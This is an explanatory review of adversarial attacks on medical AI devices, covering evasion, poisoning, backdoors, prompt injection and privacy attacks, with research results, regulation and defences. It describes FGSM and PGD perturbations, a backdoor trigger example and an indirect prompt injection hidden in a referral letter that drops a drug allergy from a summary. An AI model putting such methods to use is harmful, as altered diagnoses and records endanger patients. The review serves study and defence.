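# Adversarial attacks on medical AI and the gap in security guidance

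## Medical AI systems and the ways to attack them

Much new medical equipment contains a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. These models mark suspicious areas on mammograms, look for lesions in endoscopy video and predict insulin doses. A product of this kind that legally counts as a medical device is called an AI-enabled medical device, whether the software runs on an ordinary computer or is built into a scanner or pump.

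Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can make these models fail on purpose. Its vocabulary varies from author to author, and the best common reference is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning.

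The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that use AI. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, the latest with a decision date of 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Of these entries, 42 date from 2015 or earlier and 335 from 2025 alone. About three quarters belong to radiology. The total is uncertain because the FDA finds devices by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) gives a total of 1,357 for the period to 5 December 2025, somewhat below what the FDA's list now shows for the end of that year.

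By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses a language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Hospitals can still use language models because the agency regulates only a subset of health-care AI. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains that US device law excludes some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its advice. Software that works from written records may therefore be exempt from device law, but software that reads scans is not.

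### From scanner to clinician

In a screening mammogram, for example, the X-ray machine produces an image file and sends it over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a server that stores scans and passes them to viewing stations. The PACS forwards a copy to the AI software, which may run in the hospital or in a company's cloud. The model turns the pixel values into a score for the likelihood of cancer and often marks the suspicious area. The software returns the result, and a radiologist looks at it beside the original image and decides whether to call the woman back.

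An attacker's first opportunity comes long before that mammogram exists, when the manufacturer gathers the scans and diagnoses used to train the model. An attacker could also target the file that stores the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Finally, an attacker could alter the input at the scanner, on the network or in the archive.

The input deserves particular attention because it passes through equipment that the AI manufacturer neither makes nor controls. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined fifteen authorised devices and judged eleven open to false input data. The route they identified into MammoScreen, a breast-cancer detector, was a PACS server with a known vulnerability. For IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, it was a retinal camera whose accompanying computer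 ran Windows 7. However, this was desk research that paired known weaknesses in the surrounding equipment with published attacks on similar models, and for several devices the researchers had to guess which algorithm was inside. The study identifies plausible routes but does not establish how hard it would be to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The output is also vulnerable. Someone with access to the right server could overwrite a score on its way to the radiologist without knowing anything about machine learning. An attacker can also learn about the system by submitting inputs and collecting the scores that come back.

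### The four attack families

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the finished model alone and alters what goes into it. The altered input is an adversarial example. If *x* is the original image and *δ* the change, the attacker looks for a *δ* that makes the model give a wrong answer on *x* + *δ*, usually under the condition that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount *ε*:

|*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

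The number *ε* is the perturbation budget. On a greyscale of 256 levels, a budget of 2 lets each pixel become at most two levels lighter or darker. Random changes of that size are usually harmless, but an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all move the model's score the same way. Across hundreds of thousands of pixels, these small changes can add up to a large shift. For example, the model might score a mammogram as healthy when a radiologist can still see the tumour.

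Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training data, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. Parameter tampering is a particular worry in federated learning, where several hospitals train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of patient records, so one dishonest participant can send a malicious update. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, if an attacker adds chest X-rays with a small white square in one corner to the training set, all labeled "healthy", the model may later label any X-ray with that square as healthy. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input. Vassilev and colleagues find no other attack in the literature that requires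 both.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. In a tool that summarises patient records, for example, the software combines the developer's standing instructions with the user's request and the record, and passes it all to the model as text. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material that merely looks like them. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will process later, such as a referral letter with a hidden line that makes the summary omit a drug allergy.

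In a privacy attack, the attacker studies a model's responses to learn about the people in its training data, even if those responses are correct. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If that set consisted entirely of patients at an HIV clinic, confirming membership effectively reveals a diagnosis. Other attacks, which NIST calls data reconstruction and many medical authors call model inversion, try to recover the content of the data. Vassilev and colleagues also classify model extraction as a privacy attack. In model extraction, the attacker learns about the model's parameters or design instead of its patients, and a good enough copy of the model makes evasion easier.

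### What an attacker knows, can reach and wants

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker has to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data, and can calculate which change to each pixel will move the model's score most. Few real attackers know this much. Researchers use the white-box setting mainly as a worst-case test of a model or a defence.

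A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge of the model and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the results. This is often enough to evade a classifier, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A hospital might notice hundreds of variants of the same mammogram, but the attacker may not have to send them. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so it may be enough to train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and submit only the resulting image to the real target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters.

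A threat model states assumptions about who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. NIST's taxonomy of attacker goals covers disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results and extracting private information. For generative models it adds misuse, which means circumventing the developer's restrictions. In their threat model, Mitra and colleagues assume an outsider who gets in through a camera, sensor or other device on the hospital network and feeds false data to an AI model that has not been tampered with. A manufacturer worried about a dishonest supplier of training data needs a different threat model and different defences.

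A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacks it covers. A classifier may withstand every change within some small *ε* and still fail on a crudely cropped picture. Attackers have tended to use crude methods. The evasion attacks that Vassilev and colleagues document outside the laboratory include masks and wigs against face recognition, and cropped or blurred images against a commercial phishing detector. They give no comparable case from a hospital, so it is unclear how soon anyone will use an optimised perturbation on a mammogram, but the input still needs protection.

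### Break-ins and honest errors

Ransomware, the more familiar danger, encrypts the files on a hospital's servers, and its operators demand payment for the key. The radiologist cannot open the mammogram and the AI software receives no data, but the model's performance is unchanged. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity.

Conventional security still helps protect the model, because an attacker may need to break into the archive before altering an image there. Passwords, patches and network controls can prevent that break-in. They do much less once the altered image arrives through a legitimate channel, because it is a valid file from a trusted sender and contains no malware for a virus scanner to detect. Patching the archive's software can't fix the weakness, which lies in how the model responds to the pixels.

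Models can also fail without being attacked. When a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the new images can differ slightly in texture from the training images, and accuracy drops. Such unfamiliar data is called out-of-distribution, and NIST's taxonomy treats ordinary inaccuracy as a separate problem from attacks. The two kinds of failure may look identical to a radiologist, but they need different tests, because a trial on a representative group of patients estimates how often a model errs by accident, whereas an attacker searches for the rare input on which it errs badly.

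Incident records may not separate attacks from ordinary faults either. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse-event reports on machine-learning devices in which over 80 per cent of the events involved problems with data acquisition, with the device capturing wrong data or none. Those events need not have been malicious, but a successful attack with false data could easily be recorded as another faulty reading.

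### Who is responsible for what

Most of the formal duties fall on the manufacturer, and they last as long as the product. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam et al., 2026) describes a life cycle of early planning, design and development, regulatory submission and postmarket surveillance, with a quality management system in force throughout. During design, the manufacturer starts a risk file that lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and documents the controls. The premarket submission presents evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. After sale, the manufacturer monitors performance, reports serious incidents and corrects faults. The manufacturer has to deal with poisoning mostly at the design stage, when it chooses and checks its data. It has to anticipate evasion at that stage too, but evasion would appear only after sale.

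External review differs by jurisdiction. In the United States, the FDA reviews submissions. In the European Union, notified bodies review all but the lowest-risk devices. These are independent organisations that national authorities designate, and they also audit manufacturers afterwards and may do so unannounced. Both kinds of assessor judge the manufacturer's case rather than design the device's security, so they may also overlook a hazard that the risk file omits.

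Outsiders cannot easily tell how often manufacturers address security. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's website. For over 65 per cent of the devices, they found that the manufacturer either gave no information about how it had assessed security risk or used a method they considered inadequate. This figure probably overstates the neglect because, as IntuitionLabs notes, the FDA cautions that the public records omit most of what an application may contain.

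The hospital runs the network and the archive, decides who may log in, and connects the AI software to everything else. It can keep an old camera off the network or insist on updates, but it usually cannot inspect the model or its training data and depends on the manufacturer for both. The manufacturer cannot make a hospital replace a Windows 7 computer. A false image can therefore enter through a computer the manufacturer does not control and reach a model the hospital usually cannot inspect.

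### Law, standards and guidance

The documents that govern this work differ in how binding they are. Laws are mandatory, so a manufacturer may not sell a device in the EU unless it meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation. However, legal requirements tend to be broad, and someone has to decide what tests and paperwork are needed to show that a device is "safe".

A standard is a technical document that experts have agreed on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 14971, for example, describes risk management for medical devices. Following a standard is normally voluntary. But when the EU has formally harmonised a standard with a law, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. A law can also require the use of a standard.

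Guidance is a regulator's advice on how to satisfy the law. A manufacturer may use another method but must persuade the assessor that it works as well. Draft guidance carries less weight because the regulator may still change it, and a discussion paper carries even less. The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI in medical devices sets no current regulatory expectations, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. NIST's taxonomy is a useful voluntary reference without legal force.

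In their March 2026 review of the EU rules, Atmaca and colleagues found guidance on general IT security, risk management and postmarket surveillance for medical devices, but a gap in guidance on attacks against the learned model. Does a reading of each document, including those from the United States and Korea, support that finding?

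## Altered images that change a diagnosis

The usual reference on attacks against medical image classifiers is a 2018 preprint from Harvard and MIT, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the most prominent medical AI of the time, then used adversarial attacks to make all three fail.

The first classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a referral. The second looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and the third separated melanoma from benign moles in magnified photographs of skin. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The researchers started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images. Nearly all the successful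 medical classifiers of that period started from a similar network, so this was a fair choice. However, the melanoma model was somewhat weaker than the published system it imitated.

The researchers tried two attacks. The gradient attack changes every pixel slightly, by at most 0.02, which is about five of the 256 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1. The patch attack covers part of the image with a conspicuous pattern. The researchers optimised a single patch over the whole training set, at random positions and angles, so that it also works on images the attacker has never seen. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real images that the model most confidently assigned to the diagnosis they wanted.

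They built each white-box attack on the victim model itself. For the black-box attacks, they trained a second ResNet-50, built each attack on that model, and passed the altered images to the victim. The table gives the victim's accuracy.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Gradient attack, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient attack, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
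| Patch attack, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch attack, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of zero means that the attack made the models get every one of these two-way decisions wrong, when random guessing would get about half right. Under the white-box gradient attack, the models' average confidence was 100 per cent, higher than on the unaltered images. The control patches reduced accuracy far less than the optimised ones, so hiding part of the image does not explain the drop.

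### How the gradient attack chooses its changes

Developers train a network by calculating a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the correct labels. The computer works out how slightly raising each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and runs the same calculation on the pixels, working out how slightly brightening each pixel would change the loss. These slopes, one per pixel, make up the gradient.

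In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

*x*adv = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *f* the model, *y* the correct label, *L* the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1.

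An illustration with invented numbers shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The image is greyscale and measures 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with values from 0 to 1. The weights have an average size of 0.005, ignoring their signs, and the attacker may change each pixel by 2/255, which is two grey levels. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so that every change pushes the score upwards. The total shift is:

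50,176 × 0.005 × 2/255 ≈ 1.97

If the model converts a score *s* into a probability of disease with the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the original score of −1 gives a probability of 27 per cent. After the attack, the score is about 0.97 and the probability about 72 per cent. A healthy patient now appears ill, although no pixel has changed by more than two levels.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel when a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.005, the typical shift is √50,176 × 0.005 × 2/255, or about 0.009, which is 224 times smaller than the shift from the attack.

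Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their weakness to largely linear behaviour across a very large number of inputs, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) recounts. The approximation gets worse as the image moves further from its starting point, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

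*x*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[*x*⁽ᵗ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*⁽ᵗ⁾), *y*))]

The step size *α* is smaller than *ε*. The projection Π brings any pixel that differs from its original value by more than *ε* back within that limit. Finlayson and colleagues used this gradient attack with 20 steps.

### Medical images and ordinary photographs

The 2018 experiment left open whether medical classifiers are unusually fragile. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) used the same three tasks, again with ResNet-50, to find the smallest budget that would make most white-box attacks succeed. A budget of 1/255, at most one grey level, was enough. PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the retina photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.43 per cent on the skin photographs. FGSM was less effective, leaving the skin classifier with 30 per cent accuracy.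 The paper cites earlier work in which attacks on everyday photographs often needed more than 8/255.

The difference is probably real, but an eightfold gap overstates it. The figure for everyday photographs comes from targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong answer. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among a thousand categories, while a two-way diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so the attacker's job is easier.

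Ma and colleagues also tested chest X-ray models with three or four possible diagnoses, counting any wrong diagnosis as a successful attack. Attacks became more successful as the number of diagnoses grew. With a budget of 0.3/255, FGSM cut accuracy to 16 per cent on the two-way task and 3 per cent on the four-way task, though the four-way model was also less accurate on unaltered images. An 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the picture would erase a change of 0.3. These results are therefore better read as a measure of the model's sensitivity than as a practical attack.

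Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that medical images often have fine texture all over, which makes the model sensitive to many regions outside the lesion. The second, which they give more weight, is that a network designed to tell a thousand kinds of object apart is far too complex for a simple medical decision. Such a network can fit the training images with a loss that rises very steeply around each one, so a small change to the image is enough to change the answer. In support, they plot the loss around individual images and find that it rises much more steeply for medical images, but the plots do not isolate the size of the network as the cause. Smaller networks are also vulnerable. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared four compact models on small medical datasets, and the performance of every one fell sharply under both FGSM and PGD.

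### When an attack carries over to another model

An attacker without the manufacturer's model parameters depends on how well an attack built on one model works on another. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied this for retina photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. They assumed an attacker who cannot query the target model and must build the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate.

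They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round gives 0. They set the budget at 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels, because this was the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

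Attacks were much more effective when the target and surrogate models shared pre-training. On retina photographs, a target pre-trained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.94 before any attack. Attacks built using a surrogate also pre-trained on ImageNet lowered it to 0.00 when the architectures matched and 0.24 when they differed. Attacks built using a randomly initialized surrogate with a different architecture lowered it only to 0.86. When both models had started from random parameters, the target's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 or 0.55, depending on whether the architectures matched.

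The pattern was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph-node slides, where attacks transferred better between randomly initialized models. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training on ImageNet had not improved accuracy on those slides, whereas it had helped considerably on the retina photographs. They suggest that the gain in accuracy and the increase in transfer go together. This is plausible, since models that rely on the same pre-trained features may share the same weaknesses, but the evidence comes from only three kinds of image.

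Attacks between models of the same architecture also became much weaker when the models were trained on different patients. The researchers split each dataset into halves with no patients in common, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. The attacks weakened even though the halves came from the same source and were about the same size.

Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies had trained the surrogate on the same data as the victim. In the black-box tests of the 2018 paper, the surrogate also had the same architecture and the same ImageNet pretraining. The accuracy of 0.01 per cent on retina photographs is therefore close to a worst case. An attack on a commercial product trained on private scans would probably do less damage, although the product would be more vulnerable if its manufacturer started from a popular public network.

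The choice of architecture can also help attackers or defenders. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) found that ResNeXt-based models resisted attacks built on other architectures better than the other models tested, and that attacks built on ResNeXt-based models were less effective against other architectures.

### Heart traces and mammograms

The attacks soon spread beyond photographs and X-rays to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a line. Standard PGD leaves small square steps in that line that no heart would produce. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of work that *Nature Medicine* published in 2020, smooths out these steps by averaging the change at each moment with the changes just before and after it. The method searches for changes that still make the model misclassify the ECG after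 this averaging.

The attack targeted a 13-layer network from a 2017 competition to detect irregular heart rhythms in short recordings from a single pair of electrodes, like those a smartwatch collects. The network classified 88 per cent of recordings correctly. After the attack, it misclassified 74 per cent of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 pairs showed the same type of rhythm. In a separate test, they correctly told the altered recording from the original 95 per cent of the time with standard PGD and 62 per cent with the smoothed version, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

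Han and colleagues also showed that the attack did not depend on one finely tuned disturbance. They added fresh random noise to an altered recording a thousand times and smoothed each result. The network got all thousand versions wrong. However, they altered stored recordings, not the signal on a patient's skin. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) makes this criticism of the earlier ECG attacks in general, and adds that noise makes it difficult to inject a precise disturbance through a sensor.

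In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argued that an attack that adds only faint noise to a mammogram leaves the tumour plainly visible, so a radiologist will notice that the software's answer does not match the image. An attack that also changed what the radiologist sees would be more dangerous. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect the fakes, to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones.

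Their detection model had correctly classified 363 test images, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them, or 69.1 per cent. Removing a cancer worked far more often (42 of 44 cases) than inserting one (209 of 319). This may be partly because the model already leaned towards negative results, having missed about 40 per cent of the genuine cancers.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked for the fakes and identified between 29 and 71 per cent of them. After a training session that showed 100 real images beside their altered versions, two of the radiologists were worse at recognising real mammograms, and the other three were not significantly better or worse at it. Radiologists may detect fewer fakes in a clinic, where they aren't usually looking for them. But the test images had a lower resolution than normal mammograms, which could have hidden useful clues.

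This failure differs from the one in the 2018 paper. If someone has removed the tumour from an image, a model that classifies the image as cancer-free is correct about what the image shows, and making the model less sensitive to small pixel changes would not help. Bortsova and colleagues had considered such attacks less likely than those using pixel noise because convincing fakes are hard to make and need large training sets. Zhou and colleagues trained their image-altering model with images from 1,284 women, a number that a research hospital could obtain but most outsiders would struggle to.

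### Foundation models and vision-language models

Much medical AI now starts from a foundation model, a large network that one organisation trains on a huge dataset and others adapt to their own tasks. In pathology, such a model converts a small square of a tissue slide into a list of numbers called features, and a much simpler classifier uses these features to identify the tissue.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used PGD to find one fixed noise pattern that makes the features a model extracts from any slide as different as possible from what they should be. The calculation needed 900 image squares and about 13 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They built the pattern using a model called UNI2-h, and it reduced that model's accuracy at telling nine tissue types apart to 12 per cent, roughly what guessing would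 achieve. Without any adjustment, the same pattern also reduced the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.2 to 25.5 per cent and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4 to 48.7 per cent. Random noise of equal strength had a negligible effect. On slides from an unrelated collection, the pattern reduced accuracy less, by about 20 per cent.

An attacker with such a pattern does not need to see the patient's slide in advance. The weakness is also in the foundation model, beneath the layer most developers work on, so several products built on the same model could inherit it. The noise is fairly strong, though. Wang and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 20 grey levels, about eight times the limit that Bortsova and colleagues chose. In that earlier study, changes to tissue slides became noticeable as the limit rose above 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe their altered images as almost indistinguishable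 from the originals, but a pathologist who knows what to look for might be able to tell them apart. They also tested the classification of small squares of tissue, not the diagnosis of a whole slide, which combines many squares.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, are vulnerable to the same techniques. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models with standard fine-tuning on medical questions did well on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell to roughly 25 or 26 per cent under PGD. Developers of commercial models keep the parameters secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. In a case study in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed a medical image after an alteration made without access to the model.

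*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these attacks, MedFocusLeak. It uses a segmentation program to find the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis and leaves that part unchanged. It then alters patches of the background so that image encoders (networks that turn pictures into features) produce features for them similar to those of a picture with a false diagnosis written on it. An additional term in the calculation shifts the model's attention away from the lesion and towards the background. The researchers computed the changes using four freely available encoders and tested them on six other models. In one example, a model classified a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal.

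The size of the effect is hard to state because the scores are not error rates. A language model graded most of the attacks, giving marks for a plausible wrong diagnosis and deducting them for irrelevant changes. The attack scored 0.79 against the open model InternVL and 0.75 against Qwen2.5-VL, but between 0.46 and 0.48 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also had some success against OpenAI's GPT-5. However, the paper's prose and its results table are inconsistent about how well rival attacks did on GPT-5, so its claim to have nearly doubled the best previous result on that model is unreliable. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

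A more direct test counted wrong classifications on 100 chest X-rays. The MedFocusLeak attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against BioMedLLaMA-Vision, a specialised medical model. It too needs large pixel changes, of up to 16 grey levels, and its score against Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to 0.43 when Ghosh and colleagues allowed changes of only four. The attack is also likely to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter.

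Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist the attack better, since Gemini and the small medical model MedVLM-R1 both had low scores. *SafeMed-R1* also reports that reasoning helped under attack. But the models Ghosh and colleagues compared differ in many other ways, including how closely their image encoders resemble the four that the attackers used. Bortsova's results suggest that this resemblance would matter.

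### Who would want to do this?

Finlayson and colleagues devoted much of their 2018 paper to why someone would attack medical AI. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers try to avoid paying for unnecessary ones. Fraud is already common, and by one estimate it cost up to $272 billion in 2011. The researchers expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain treatments. Anyone who could secretly manipulate the algorithm's output could then influence which treatments insurers paid for.

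A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had required a melanoma classifier to approve each operation, such a doctor could have added noise to pictures of borderline moles to get the operations approved. A human reviewer would have had trouble objecting, because specialists disagree about borderline moles. An insurer could alter retina photographs so that fewer patients qualified for surgery. A drug company might alter scans in a clinical trial if the regulator let software measure whether the tumours had shrunk.

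A dishonest dermatologist could cheat more easily by submitting a photograph of somebody else's melanoma than by altering the patient's own image, but an insurer might detect the swap. According to the 2018 paper, medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each new picture with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. An adversarial example passes both checks because it is a picture of the right patient.

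That reply works only if insurers carry out such checks and use image classifiers to approve claims. In a blog post, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019), the policy paper's lead author, conceded that attacks on imaging were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator using image analysis for approvals. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would use the technique to hurt patients, since researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it.

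In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) started from the billing codes that insurers already process with machine learning. Doctors choose these codes with the insurer's reaction in mind. For instance, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to refuse, and to list component conditions such as high blood pressure instead. The codes are all accurate, but choosing them this way changes the insurer's decision. Finlayson and colleagues consider this similar to a mild adversarial attack and expect software to make it more systematic.

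A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and some image classifiers change their answer when a picture is rotated slightly. Finlayson thought that many doctors would be comfortable choosing a favourable angle, or the best of several photographs, but would hesitate to submit a fake. This seems right, and it gives less reason to expect attacks that use pixel noise in particular, since the *Science* article says that deliberately adding such noise would be overt fraud. Scrupulous doctors would therefore avoid it, and others might find it simpler to use a borrowed photograph, so pixel noise would mainly suit an attacker who expects an audit.

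Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, criticized the article on different grounds. He compared adversarial examples to the workarounds that people use to correct a system's mistakes, and argued that the article's recommendations could do more harm than good. One of the article's own hypothetical examples partly supports his argument. In it, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller words the record so that an insurer's risk algorithm will approve the prescription. If the doctor is right, blocking the manipulation would hurt the patient.

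Outsiders have no claims to submit and would need to break in. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found over 45 million medical images freely accessible on more than 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Attackers could use such images to train a surrogate model, though being able to read an image does not necessarily mean being able to replace it. An outsider who gained full control of a hospital's systems could overwrite the result, so adversarial noise would appeal mainly to someone who could alter the images but not the report.

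### Real incidents

The direct statements about whether such attacks have occurred in practice date from 2019. The *Science* article of March 2019 said that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the article's authors worked, likewise wrote that year that adversarial examples had yet to have a significant real-world impact. The NIST taxonomy of 2025 gives no hospital case either, and the medical attacks of 2025 and 2026 described above were all researchers' own experiments, so these sources contain no confirmed malicious case in clinical use.

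A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that no one has tried one, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary fault. To prove tampering, an investigator would need something to compare the image with, so Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured.

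## Defending an image classifier, tested on cancer pathology

Manufacturers cannot keep every altered image away from their software, so researchers have also tried to build models that withstand altered images. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues attacked two kinds of neural network that classify cancers from tissue slides, then tried to make both more resistant to attack.

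One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and builds its answer from local details such as edges. The other was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others. The main task was sorting kidney cancers into three subtypes. The researchers trained on slides from 897 patients in a public collection and tested on 249 patients from Aachen. A harder second task was separating the two main types of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 from Bern for testing. Since a whole slide is too large for either network, they took 100 random tiles from each slide, classified every tile and averaged the results.

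The researchers attacked with PGD, the gradient attack that takes many small steps, at three budgets. The table gives the AUC on the kidney task, including for models hardened by adversarial training, which is explained below.

| Kidney cancer model | Unaltered | *ε* = 0.00025 | *ε* = 0.00075 | *ε* = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
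| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

On the stomach task, ResNet's AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, then 0.029 and finally 0.000, the worst possible score. The transformer's AUC started at 0.768 and again fell significantly less.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is about 0.4 of a grey level, too small to be preserved in an ordinary 8-bit file. A practical attacker would need a larger change, and the transformer lost its advantage when the budget was much larger. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks, on 450 individual tiles. At a budget of 0.0015, it succeeded on 49 per cent of tiles against ResNet and 13 per cent against the transformer. At 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, the figures were 55 and 56 per cent.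 Both models had probably failed completely at that budget, because different attacks stopped at the same percentage for each model, as they would if it had classified only about 55 per cent of the tiles correctly before the attack. The comparison includes no budget between 0.4 and 25 grey levels, the range a realistic attack would most likely use.

The evidence on when the noise becomes visible is thin. One doctor looked at three tiles, each attacked at 50 strengths, and said whether any noise was detectable. The estimated threshold for detection was 0.19 for noise built on ResNet and 0.13 for noise built on the transformer, or roughly 48 and 33 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues had found that changes to tissue slides became noticeable at a small fraction of those levels. By either estimate, nobody would see a change of 0.4 grey levels.

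### Are transformers safer?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. Later work weakens that advice. The fixed noise pattern that Wang and colleagues built for pathology foundation models degraded seven of them, all vision transformers. In the journal version of that study, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues also applied the pattern to two convolutional models. The accuracy of one of these, KimiaNet, fell from 93 to 47 per cent on one dataset.

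The two studies are compatible. Wang's pattern changes pixels by up to 20 grey levels, about 50 times the largest change allowed in the table above. Transformers seem to resist very small changes better but to lose that advantage as the changes grow.

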